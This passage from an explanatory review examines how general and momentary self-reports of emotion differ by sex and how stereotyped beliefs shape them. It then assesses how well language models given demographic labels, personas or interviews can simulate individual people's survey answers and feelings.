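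The women's momentary ratings of overall intensity and expression were higher than the men's. One reason may be that the women rated their conversations as more intimate (3.21 against 2.61), and both sexes felt more intense emotions in intimate conversations. When the researchers took intimacy into account, the difference in intensity disappeared. Another possible reason is that people generalise when asked about emotion in general, even a few minutes after the event.

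Students' happiness depended more on the other person's sex than on their own. Men rated their happiness 3.39 on average after talking to a woman and 3.07 after talking to a man. Women rated theirs 3.32 on average after talking to a man and 3.14 after talking to a woman.

### How strong the evidence is

With only 70 students, the study could easily have missed a real difference between women's and men's momentary sadness. Their general self-descriptions of sadness differed by about half a standard deviation. If their momentary averages had differed by as much, a study of this size would have found a significant difference only a little more than half the time. Most conversations also involved very little sadness, so the ratings had little room to differ.

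The evidence on happiness is better. The gap in self-described positive emotion was about 0.9 standard deviations. A study of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large in the momentary ratings too, but the momentary averages were almost identical.

The students were not typical, because the researchers had originally chosen them for a study of close relationships and about three quarters had an insecure attachment style. Barrett and colleagues report the same pattern in two earlier, unpublished studies that did not select participants this way. Those studies collected momentary reports over two to three months, and not only during social interactions.

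A 1998 experiment by Robinson, Johnson and Shields also found larger sex differences in retrospective reports than in momentary ones. But some studies do find differences in the moment. *Real-life Psychological Experiences and Cardiac Autonomic Physiology* (2025) followed middle-aged heart attack survivors for a week. The women gave higher momentary ratings of negative feelings, including sadness, anger and loneliness, than the men did, while ratings of positive feelings did not differ. The women also reported stressful moments more often, so their weeks may have been harder. Women and men may therefore not always feel the same in the moment, but general self-descriptions can show a difference that momentary reports from the same people do not.

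### Beliefs, comparisons and attention

Barrett and colleagues consider three explanations for this. One is that people use beliefs about their sex to fill gaps in memory. A woman who cannot add up all her feelings over several years might reason that women are emotional, so she must be too.

Another explanation is that people use different comparisons for different ratings. Someone filling in a general questionnaire may compare herself with the average person, but when she rates her feelings after a conversation, she may compare them with how she usually feels. If everyone did this, women could feel more than men and the momentary ratings would not show it.

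Women may also pay more attention to their emotions, talk about them more and remember them in more detail. *Sex Differences in Emotional Awareness* (Feldman Barrett, Lane and colleagues, 2000) provides some support for this. In seven samples of students and other adults, participants read short scenes, such as one where a best friend wins a prize that both friends wanted, and described how each person would feel. Answers that named a specific emotion scored higher than answers such as "I'd feel bad", and answers that combined several emotions scored higher still. Women scored higher than men in all seven samples. Vocabulary did not explain the difference in the three samples where the researchers had measured it. Women's general self-descriptions might therefore partly reflect better memory for emotions they really had.

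These explanations have different consequences for models. If beliefs fill the gaps, a general self-description can contain the stereotype that a researcher wants to test. If women remember their emotions better, men's self-descriptions may leave more out. The 1998 study cannot separate these possibilities because it did not measure what the students believed about women and men.

### The accessibility model

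*Belief and Feeling* (Robinson and Clore, 2002) developed the explanation about beliefs into a general theory of how people report their emotions, called the accessibility model. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* (Hetland, 2022) summarises its main idea: people use the most specific source of information they can still reach. There are four sources, and which one a person uses depends on the question and on how much time has passed. Suppose a woman quarrels with her brother about who should look after their father.

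1. **Present experience.** During the quarrel, she can report her anger directly. This source lasts only as long as the feeling, because nobody can store an emotion and feel it again on demand.
2. **Memory of the episode.** That evening the anger has gone, but she remembers hanging up on him and pacing around the kitchen. She can work out from these details how she must have felt.
3. **Beliefs about situations.** Two years later, she remembers only that they quarrelled. She may fill in the rest from what she believes about family quarrels, for instance that they are sad.
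4. **Beliefs about identity.** When a questionnaire asks how she generally reacts to conflict, no single quarrel can answer it. She may rely on what she believes about herself, such as "I'm not an angry person", or about women.

The theory also covers hypothetical questions. If someone asks her how she would feel after such a quarrel, and she has never had one, she can answer only from her beliefs.

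*Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) describes a test of the theory in which Robinson and Clore timed people's answers. For periods of up to a few weeks, people took longer to rate their emotions as the period grew, as if they were recalling episodes and adding them up. But they answered about the last few years roughly as quickly as about the last few months, which suggests that for longer periods they had stopped searching for episodes and were consulting a general belief.

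A larger study did not find this switch. Walentynowicz, Schneider and Stone (2018), in *The effects of time frames on self-report*, had 469 American adults rate six emotions, pain and stress over 12 periods, from "now" to "last year" and "in general". Participants took longer to answer as the period grew, with no consistent levelling off. Beyond two weeks, the increase slowed significantly only for anger. People may therefore keep searching for episodes even when asked about a whole year.

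The wording may explain part of the disagreement. The earlier experiments used vague periods such as "last few months", while this one mostly used exact ones such as "last 3 months", which may encourage people to search their memories. Its only vague period was "in general", and people answered it faster than "last year" for happiness, calm and anger. So the failed replication casts doubt on a sudden switch at a particular point, but it doesn't rule out that beliefs influence general answers.

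It also shows how much answers depend on the period a question covers. On a five-point scale, people rated their sadness about half a point lower "in general" than over the last year. A longer period may bring more serious events to mind. In an earlier experiment that Walentynowicz and colleagues describe, people asked about their anger over a year thought of major events, while those asked about a week thought of minor irritations. A survey about how people felt over the past year can therefore give different figures from one about how the same people feel in general.

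Robinson and Barrett looked for the influence of beliefs more directly, in three small studies with 150 students in total. When students rated their emotions over long periods, their quick answers matched their self-esteem more closely than their slow ones did. This pattern did not appear when they rated what they felt "right now". The studies support part of the theory, but they don't show that people borrow from stereotypes, because self-esteem is a belief about oneself, not a group.

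### Feelings in maths lessons

Bieg, Goetz and Lipnevich (2014), in *What Students Think They Feel Differs from What They Really Feel*, asked 225 German and Swiss secondary school students how much enjoyment, pride, anger and anxiety they generally experienced in maths lessons. Over the next two weeks, a handheld computer prompted the students at a random point in each lesson to rate the same emotions on the same five-point scale.

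The German students' average anger was 2.76 in the general answers and 1.97 in the lessons. Their pride fell from 2.51 to 1.95 and their anxiety from 1.79 to 1.51, while their enjoyment hardly changed. The Swiss students reported more enjoyment in lessons than in general, and their anxiety did not differ significantly between the two. The questions also differed slightly, since the Swiss students rated their feelings "right now" and the German students rated them for the current lesson.

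The size of the gap depended on how good students thought they were at maths. The study estimated that students with average confidence overstated their anger by 0.77 points compared with what they reported in lessons. The gap was 1.11 points for students one standard deviation below average in confidence and 0.43 points for those one standard deviation above. More confident students overstated their pride more. We would expect this pattern if students answered the general question partly from their belief that they were good or bad at maths.

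These beliefs are personal, but they can also follow stereotypes about a group. Bieg and colleagues cite a study led by Thomas Goetz in which girls reported more maths anxiety than boys when asked about it in general, but about the same amount when asked during lessons. The girls' lower confidence in their ability explained part of the difference. A model that answered "anxious" for a girl in a maths lesson would match many girls' general descriptions of themselves, but their reports during lessons don't support treating girls as more anxious than boys.

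### Whether momentary reports capture the moment

Momentary reports may be inaccurate too. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, question the assumption that people who are asked about the present moment report on it. A person who is asked "How angry were you just before the signal?" may have felt no anger then but mention an annoyance from an hour earlier, because that seems more helpful.

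In a small telephone study, the researchers asked participants which period they had thought about when rating their momentary feelings. After minimal training, 68% said they had focused on the moment before the call, compared with 98% after more extensive training. This is encouraging for carefully run studies, but many studies do not report whether they trained their participants.

The comparisons people make when they rate their feelings are harder to deal with. Stone and colleagues describe an experiment in which some groups received more painful pressure than others, but the groups' average pain ratings did not differ because people judged each stimulus against the others they had received. If people judge their emotions in the same way, women who feel sad more often than men might adjust their idea of what counts as "very sad" and end up with the same average rating as men. Nobody knows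 whether this happens with everyday emotions, but if it does, it would support the explanation that the students in the 1998 study used different comparisons for the two kinds of question.

Participants also typically miss 15% to 30% of the signals. If people are less likely to respond during a quarrel, the reports will contain too few angry moments.

Heart rate cannot show how accurately people report their fear, because excitement also makes the heart beat faster. Hetland asked BASE jumpers, who parachute from cliffs, to fill in a questionnaire straight after landing and again the next day. They reported little fear both times, but almost all of them had been close to their maximum heart rate before the jump, even though they had moved little or not at all for at least half an hour. They may have been frightened on the cliff and forgotten it in the pleasure of landing, or they may have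 been mostly excited.

There is, then, no measure of feelings that can be used to check all the others. A report made in the moment relies less on memory than a general self-description does, so it is better evidence of how someone felt on a particular afternoon. But it is still the person's judgement of a feeling, expressed in words or numbers that someone else chose.

### When women are angrier than they are sad

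Self-reports do not always follow stereotypes. In *The Rocky Road from Experience to Expression of Emotions*, Sasse, van Breen and colleagues (2021) showed participants an invented blog post in which a man argued that women are suited to nursing and teaching young children but should not try to become engineers. Participants rated their emotions immediately after reading it.

In the first study, 103 women rated their anger 5.29 out of 7 on average and their sadness 4.12. In the second, 317 women rated their anger 4.97 and their sadness 3.32. A third study included men, who reacted with less anger than the women. A model that predicts sadness for women and anger for men would be wrong about this situation.

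The post insulted women, so the result does not show that women are generally angrier than men. The accessibility model is also a reason for caution, because most participants probably believed that sexism ought to make women angry, and this belief could have raised their ratings even though the post was fresh in their minds. But the result shows that what has just happened can affect women's reports more than the general belief that women are sad rather than angry.

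The women also intended to express less anger than they felt. In the second study, they rated their anger at 4.97 and their intended expression of it at 4.30. Trained raters scored the anger in the women's written replies to the post at an average of only 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, though the two scales are too different for a direct comparison. Women who worried more about personal costs, such as seeming like a troublemaker, wrote less angry replies. Women also held back sadness, and men held back both emotions to a smaller extent, although the researchers had expected this restraint to be specific to women's anger.

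A language model would have access only to the replies. In the second study, the correlation between the anger women reported and the anger in their replies was 0.31, so the replies only weakly indicated how angry each woman was.

### What this means for text by a group's members

Most writing about feelings is probably retrospective, general or both. People write memoirs years after the events, and they describe what they are usually like in advice, profiles and blog posts. If such writing depends on beliefs the way questionnaire answers do, even what a group's members honestly write about themselves will contain stereotypes. This is an inference, since none of these studies examined the text that language models learn from.

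A small bias in memory could have a large effect on a model's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 women and 100 men each have a serious argument, and that in both groups 45 are mainly sad and 55 mainly angry. A few years later they all write about it. Ten of the angry women now remember sadness, because that seems more like them, and ten of the sad men remember anger for the same reason. As a result, 55 of the women describe sadness, but 35 of the men do. A model that matched these proportions and always gave its most probable answer would answer "sadness" for every woman and "anger" for every man, even though both groups had felt sadness and anger at the same rates.

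People also generalise from single episodes when they judge someone else's feelings. In *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day* (Barrett and Bliss-Moreau, 2009), students saw faces showing an emotion, each with a sentence that explained it, such as "got yelled at by the boss". They later saw the faces alone and quickly judged whether each person was "emotional" or "having a bad day". They chose "emotional" more often for women, even though every face had come with an explanation. If people write the way these students judged, they will attribute emotions to character more often when describing women than when describing men.

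People may be especially likely to describe their feelings in stereotyped ways when they name their own group. Someone who begins a sentence with "As a woman, I" is already thinking about her identity, so beliefs about women come to mind easily. A persona prompt also names the group, but it gives the language model no present experience or memory of the person's life. That leaves something similar to the last two sources in the accessibility model, which are people's beliefs about such situations and about such people.

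Shared beliefs might also help explain why Wang and colleagues often found no significant difference between what members of a group wrote about themselves and what outsiders wrote when imitating them. But outsiders may know some groups well, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

The bias need not always favour the stereotype. A woman who was furious when everyone expected tears has a good reason to write about it, and some people post while they are still angry. Researchers could test the inference by comparing how often the stereotyped emotion appears in messages people sent during an event and in accounts the same people wrote a year later.

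### "Lived experience" as a standard of comparison

Researchers sometimes say whether a model's answers match a group's "lived experience", which can mean what people felt at the time, what they remember, or how they describe their lives in general. A test on ISEAR, for example, compares a model's answers with memories.

A model that predicted much more sadness for women than for men would agree with the students' questionnaires in the 1998 study, but it would greatly overstate the small difference in their ratings after conversations. A researcher who had only the questionnaires might conclude that the model understood women's feelings, when the model's predictions and the women's answers could both reflect the same belief about women.

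What people say about their own feelings is still worth taking seriously. The studies compare averages, so they can't show that a particular woman is less sad than she thinks. Bieg and colleagues also cite evidence that general self-descriptions predict people's later choices better than momentary reports do. A girl who believes that maths makes her anxious may drop the subject even if she is no more anxious in lessons than the boy beside her. A teacher who wants to prevent that needs to know both what she believes and what she feels in class.

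## Why a group label says little about one person's feelings

Even if researchers knew exactly how sad women and men are, on average, after a serious argument, they could infer very little from those averages about how sad one particular woman would be. People within a group usually differ from one another far more than the group averages do.

### A small difference between two groups

In an invented example, sadness after an argument follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread among women and men, but the women's mean is 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7, the means could be 4.15 for women and 3.85 for men.

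Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Then:

- The two curves overlap by 2Φ(−0.1), or 92%.
- If the groups are equally large, each mean lies 0.1 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within each group is 1. The label therefore explains 0.01/1.01 of the total variance, or about 1%.
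- The difference between a random woman and a random man has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2. The woman is therefore the sadder of the two with a probability of Φ(0.2/√2), or 56%.

Someone who always bet on the woman would be wrong 44% of the time. Knowing a person's gender would reduce the typical error in guessing their exact rating by only about half a percent.

| Difference between the means, in standard deviations | Overlap | Variance explained by the label | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores higher |
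|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 17% | 74% |
| 2 | 32% | 50% | 92% |

In the 1998 study by Barrett and colleagues, women's and men's general descriptions of their sadness differed by about 0.5 standard deviations, and their descriptions of their positive emotion differed by about 0.9. The label becomes a good guide to the individual only when the difference is about 2 standard deviations, which is roughly the difference between men's and women's heights.

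A small difference between groups can still matter at the extremes. In the first example, 2.9% of women and 1.8% of men are more than two standard deviations sadder than the midpoint, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. A charity that helps very sad people should expect to see more women than men. But 97% of women are not that sad, so the ratio is no reason to think that a particular woman is.

### From a group figure to one person

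The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures that describe only groups. For example, a group's average sadness could be 4 because everyone feels about 4, or because half the group feels 1 and half feels 7, with nobody near 4.

A group figure can justify a probability about one person. If 60% of women feel mainly sad after an argument, a woman we know nothing else about has a 60% chance of feeling mainly sad after one. The mistake is to turn that probability into "she is sad", as a model does when it must name a single emotion.

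An assistant that answered "sadness" for every woman would be wrong about 40% of them. The errors would all affect women who reacted differently from the majority. A woman who usually gets angry would get the wrong answer after nearly every argument, and consulting more assistants that always answer "sadness" would not help her.

### The case for simulation

Researchers who replace survey respondents with a model often only need to know how a group would answer, and the case for simulation is stronger there than for predicting individuals. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and compared its answers with theirs. The model came close to the real vote shares, and its answers followed those of most subgroups. It also matched roughly 85% to 89% of the participants' reported votes, but did poorly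 on independents who leaned towards neither party.

*Out of One, Many* argues that a model has learned many different patterns of opinion, each linked to a demographic group, rather than one uniform bias. A suitable description in the prompt can bring out the matching one. Argyle and colleagues call this property algorithmic fidelity.

However, the descriptions included the participants' party and ideology, which strongly predict how most Americans will vote. The poor results for independents suggest that much of the accuracy came from these details, and no comparable label predicts whether someone is sad.

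A simulation can match a group's distribution of feelings exactly and still often be wrong about individual members. If 60% of a group is sad and 40% is angry, a model that randomly answers "sad" 60% of the time and "angry" 40% of the time has the right distribution. But its answer is correct for a randomly chosen member only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always answers "sad" is correct for 60% of members but never answers "angry". With only the group label, a model can't both match the distribution and be correct for 60% of members.

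Later evidence on groups is mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test on a large European survey in which naming the country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The results varied widely between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of simulating respondents with GPT-5.4. The quick way did at least as well, but both differed meaningfully from real samples.

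### Replacing the whole identity

Several studies from 2026 examined how much a label changes a model's answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave Mistral-7B, a small base model, survey questions together with two facts about the respondent, such as "Asian" and "Hindu". The respondents' real answers came from 15 rounds of a Pew Research Center panel in the United States. Robbani measured the probability the model gave each answer letter, then replaced both facts and measured the probabilities again.

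Naming the correct group instead of another one brought the model's answers closer to that group's real answers by about 0.004 on average. The model's total error was about 0.37, so the correct label removed less than 2% of it. In one example, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 was 11 percentage points, but the model's answer changed by only 1.7 percentage points.

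On another set of questions, the effect was 3.2% of the error for the base model and 3.9% for its post-trained version. It was largest, at almost 10%, for combinations of race and political ideology. These figures apply only to letter probabilities, since Robbani did not test answers in the model's own words.

The model had learned more about the groups than its answers showed. A simple statistical method using some of the model's internal numbers predicted the groups' answers 21% to 31% better than the model itself did. But an even simpler method, which ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question, did better still. For combinations of age and party, the errors were 0.30 for the model's answers, 0.21 for the method using internal numbers and 0.13 for the average of the other groups. The average worked so well because different groups answer the same question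 similarly.

### Several labels at once

Adding labels should tell us more about a person, since a 70-year-old Catholic widow belongs to a smaller and more distinctive group than women in general. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested whether models use this extra information. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to estimate how 1,000 people with one, two or three given characteristics would answer questions from the same Pew panel.

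The test compares the errors a model makes when a prompt labels someone only "Black", only "Republican", or both. Each label alone produces characteristic errors. If both labels affect the model's answers about a Black Republican, its errors should resemble the two sets added together. If only one label does, they should resemble the set for that label.

In 75% to 82% of cases, a single set of errors was the better match. Because chance affects such comparisons, Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated that the figure would be about 40% for a model that combined both labels perfectly and 84% for one that always dropped a label. GPT-4o-mini scored 78%, much closer to the second. With three labels, adding up all three sets of errors gave the best match in only 8% to 10% of cases.

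The models kept the label that mattered more to real respondents only 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance would predict. They tended to drop race and religion, which most strongly influenced people's real answers. Telling the models to combine both identities or to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

Real groups differed more from the population as labels were combined, and the differences were roughly additive. A second label therefore adds information, at least about opinions. But a longer list of labels in a prompt may make a user more confident in the answer without making it more specific to one person.

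### Predicting particular people

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict how each of 500 members of a Dutch panel, which surveys the same people for years, answered in 2023. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose exactly the answer the person had given.

| What GPT-5.4 knew about the person | Exact matches |
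|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts, such as age, income and household | 50.7% |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers most relevant to the question | 53.1% |

Adding 34 facts about a person corrected about three answers in a hundred. It improved the overall distribution of answers more, and the distance from the real distribution fell from 0.53 to 0.38. But even with earlier answers included, the simulated respondents did not form the same clusters as the real ones.

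The models came closest to people's answers on family and household, politics and religion. They did worst on social integration, leisure and personality, where answers depend more on a person's experiences and how they judge themselves. Questions about feelings are more like these. Accuracy was similar for women and men and across age groups. It was much lower for people with unusual answers, as we would expect if the models mostly predicted common answers.

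### Models that barely react and models that exaggerate

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that models exaggerate differences between groups. Some of the studies differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Model | Form of the answer | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbani | Mistral-7B, base | probabilities of answer letters | error removed by naming the right group | under 2% |
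| Grief-Albert and colleagues | three post-trained models | 100 free-text answers per question | size of group differences, relative to the real ones | about 2 times |
| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | GPT-4o-mini | estimate for 1,000 people | distance of each group from the population, relative to the real one | 1.9 times for gender, 1.0 for race |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Llama 2 (70b) | the most probable emotion word | "anger" answers for men per answer for women | 5.1 |

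The difference in measures alone can produce opposite conclusions. Robbani's measure counts net movement towards the right group's answers, so movement away cancels out movement towards them. If the right label moved the answer 10 points closer to the truth on half the questions and 10 points further away on the other half, the result would be zero, even though the model reacted strongly. The base model's answers were often about as likely to move in the wrong direction as the right one. But cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the movement in the age example was small.

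The form of the answer also affects how large a difference appears. Robbani's method shows a small difference in probability at its actual size. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, so a small difference can change the word the model gives.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small base models with their trained versions, changing one of 57 characteristics at a time. To isolate the effect of training, every model always chose between answers A and B. After training, the average effect of a characteristic on the log odds of an answer was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as before, depending on the model. At 4.96 times the strength, a characteristic that had raised the probability of an answer from 50% to 55% would raise it to 73%.

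In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on examples strengthened the effects of personal characteristics in 157 of 171 combinations of characteristic and task, but the effect of gender became weaker in all three tasks. When Zhou and colleagues compared the models with real surveys, the version that responded more strongly to these characteristics sometimes matched people's answers less closely. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage, but the models still made mistakes about how the groups ranked.

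The same model can also exaggerate the effect of one label and not another. GPT-4o-mini gave most characteristics a similar amount of influence, while real people's answers depended much more on some than on others. For the average gender group to match the whole population, about 4% of respondents would have to change their answer, compared with about 9% for the average religious group. The model's figures were 7% and 9%. It exaggerated the gender difference, which was the smallest among real people, and got the size of the religious difference about right.

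The apparent conflict therefore probably comes from differences in measures and answer formats, as well as from the uneven effects of post-training. To confirm this, researchers would have to test the same models on the same questions in several formats and report the size and direction of each change.

### Interviews and surveys

If a label contains so little information, the obvious remedy is to tell the model more about the person. Park, Zou and colleagues did this on a large scale in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised 2026). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories, families, work and views. The participants also answered surveys, and repeated them two weeks later.

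Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The researchers removed those questions, and others that overlapped with them, from its input.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short self-description by the participant | 59.7% |
| Demographic details, such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
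| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic details were barely more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of those predictions and the consistency of people's own answers. More than a quarter of the predictions based on the interview and survey were still wrong, though people also contradicted themselves on about a fifth of the questions.

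An earlier version of this study became known for a higher figure. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that simulations based on interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers. That is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure in the revised study (59.3 is 75% of 79.5).

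Better training did not make up for missing information. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. It reached 62.2% when given only demographic details and 75.2% when given interviews and surveys. This is good evidence that the main limit was the label, rather than how well the model used it.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the simulations reflected the specific person being simulated. A simulation based on demographic details matched the person's answers 61% of the time, but it matched the answers of a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. A simulation based on the interview and survey matched the person's answers 73% of the time and those of the uninformed simulation 64% of the time.

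Much less than two hours of interview may be enough. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Interviews were more useful than survey answers for questions about subjects including well-being. They sometimes contained the answer and sometimes let the model infer it. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

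The gain from earlier survey answers was much larger than in the Dutch test, probably in part because the American participants answered both sets of questions at about the same time in the same survey, while the Dutch answers came from earlier years and different questionnaires.

Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of how people played games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographic details, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. What people say about themselves may not reveal how they act when money is at stake, or how they feel in the moment. The study did not try to predict each person's feelings in the moment. Interviews and surveys did raise the correlation with people's own personality test scores from 0.73 to 0.86, but those scores came from general self-descriptions.

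### Personality

Personality might be more closely connected to feelings than age or gender is. In *Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people read the same 3,111 short texts, including news reports, Reddit posts and accounts of everyday experiences. They chose which of six emotions they felt, or "neutral". They had also taken two personality tests, one for the Big Five traits that most psychologists use and one for the popular Myers-Briggs types.

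The researchers sorted the readers into six groups with similar Big Five scores. Readers in every group agreed more with each other than with people outside the group. The gap was widest in a group of very conscientious and open readers, at 61% against 35%, but this group had only three members. In the largest group, with 11 members, agreement was 49% within the group and 41% with outsiders, so even people with similar personalities often felt different things about the same text.

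Yang and colleagues report that personality information improved models' predictions, and that Big Five scores worked better than Myers-Briggs types. The models still had trouble predicting how a particular reader would react, especially to social media posts. The study had only 36 readers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of personality from that of other things group members may have shared.

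A more detailed description of people does not always help a model predict their behaviour. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and detailed descriptions for predicting what consumers do. Predictions were 61.8% accurate with descriptions that gave only age and gender. With detailed customer profiles of the kind marketing departments use, accuracy was 52.7% for profiles written by a model and 50.7% for those written by experts.

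These profiles describe an ideal customer, not a real person who was interviewed, so the extra details may have been wrong for many of the people. Details also have to be relevant to the question, since the short self-descriptions in the American study were presumably accurate but added nothing.

### The present situation

All of this information describes what a person is generally like, but feelings change within a day. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) argues that simulations neglect this. It cites a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variation in personality-related behaviour was within the same person from one occasion to another, rather than between people. That share includes some measurement error.

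If sadness varied in the same way, even knowing exactly how sad each person usually is would explain only about 27% of the variation from moment to moment. A gender label that explains 1% of the differences between people would explain about 0.3% of that variation.

A written persona usually stays the same in every situation. Harry and Feng propose adding a step where the situation first selects one of the person's identities, such as parent, employee or friend, and the model then answers from that identity. For example, the same woman might hide her anger from her boss but show it to her brother.

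Researchers have offered a proof, under two stated assumptions, that a fixed persona, however detailed, cannot reproduce how a particular person responds to particular situations. It is less clear how far this applies to a rich interview. If a woman says in an interview that she shouts at her brother but never at colleagues, a model could use this once it learns who she has quarrelled with.

In tests on Reddit data, fixed personas behaved almost the same in every situation, while real people varied far more. The new method came closer to the real variation on all five personality traits. In a second test, on advertisements for a clinical trial, it reproduced the overall effect of trust in the health system, but not the main finding that the best advertisement depended on how much a person trusted the system.

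The method therefore made the simulated people more changeable, but no more like the individuals they represented. For every system that Harry and Feng tested, almost no part of the answers was specific to one person in one situation. A test for feelings could combine the two approaches by giving a model someone's interview and a description of what has just happened, then comparing its answer with that person's own report of how they felt at that moment.
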